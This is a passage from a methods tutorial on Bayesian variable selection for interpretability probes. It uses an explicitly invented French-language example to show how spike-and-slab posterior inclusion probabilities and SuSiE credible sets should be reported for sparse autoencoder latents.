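Their model excluded two well-known measures of sentiment but kept others. This is evidence that the excluded measures add little to the ones in the model, but they may still be informative on their own. Joint inclusion probabilities would help to distinguish redundant measures from uninformative ones.

### An invented example

The following probe for French is invented, but its probabilities follow from the spike-and-slab formulas. A researcher has 1,000 labelled texts, half of them French, and another 1,000 for testing. The dictionary has 16,384 latents. The prior expects five relevant latents, and the slab's variance equals the noise variance. Six latents stand out:

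| Latent | Active on | z | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Common French words | 60 | over 0.999 |
| B1 | Accents and contractions | 7.10 | 0.31 |
| B2 | Accents and contractions | 7.08 | 0.26 |
| B3 | Accents and contractions | 7.06 | 0.23 |
| B4 | Accents and contractions | 7.04 | 0.20 |
| C | French place names | 5.0 | 0.72 |

The four B latents have correlations of at least 0.98 with one another. For simplicity, A, the B group and C are uncorrelated.

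SBR selects A, B1 and C, but the posterior probability that these are exactly the latents that belong is only about 0.13. B1 is the right member of its group with probability 0.31, and C belongs with probability 0.72. There is also about a 40% chance that at least one of the other 16,378 latents belongs, because their tiny PIPs add up to about 0.5. If the researcher reports only that the probe uses three latents and classifies 94.3% of test texts correctly, the report is accurate, but a reader would probably conclude that these three latents are the ones that matter.

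Reporting the latents with a PIP above 0.5 is worse. The list would contain A and C, so it would include the doubtful latent and omit the whole B group, even though at least one member of that group almost certainly belongs in the subset.

SuSiE's 95% credible sets are {A} and {B1, B2, B3, B4}. C is missing from them for an instructive reason. A third effect would typically give C a probability of about 0.84, and the rest would be spread so thinly that a 95% set would need several thousand latents. The purity filter discards that set. At the 80% level, C would form a set by itself. The researcher should therefore list C separately, with its PIP, and show how all three results depend on the prior:

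| Result | Main prior | One latent expected | 25 latents expected | Slab variance 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A belongs | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| At least one of B1–B4 belongs | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| C belongs | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.21 |

A better summary would read:

> Latent A is informative about whether a text is French, and so is at least one of B1, B2, B3 and B4, but we can't tell from our texts which of the four. Latent C may add information, but the probability that it does ranges from 0.21 to 0.93 depending on the prior. On 1,000 test texts that we did not use for selection, A alone is 93.9% accurate. Adding any one of the B latents gives 94.1% to 94.3%, and adding C as well makes no clear difference. The standard error of each figure is about 0.7 points. These results apply to one SAE and to this mixture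 of languages.

The accuracy figures show that the probe works, but they can't determine which B latent to keep or whether to include C. The researcher should also report whether the method passed a calibration test on simulated labels, and whether similar latents appeared when they refitted the probe on other SAEs.

The two open questions require different data. For the B group, the researcher needs texts chosen to separate the four latents, such as French typed without accents. For C, doubling the number of texts would probably be enough. If C's weight is as large as it now appears, z would rise to about 7 and the PIP would exceed 0.999 under all four priors.
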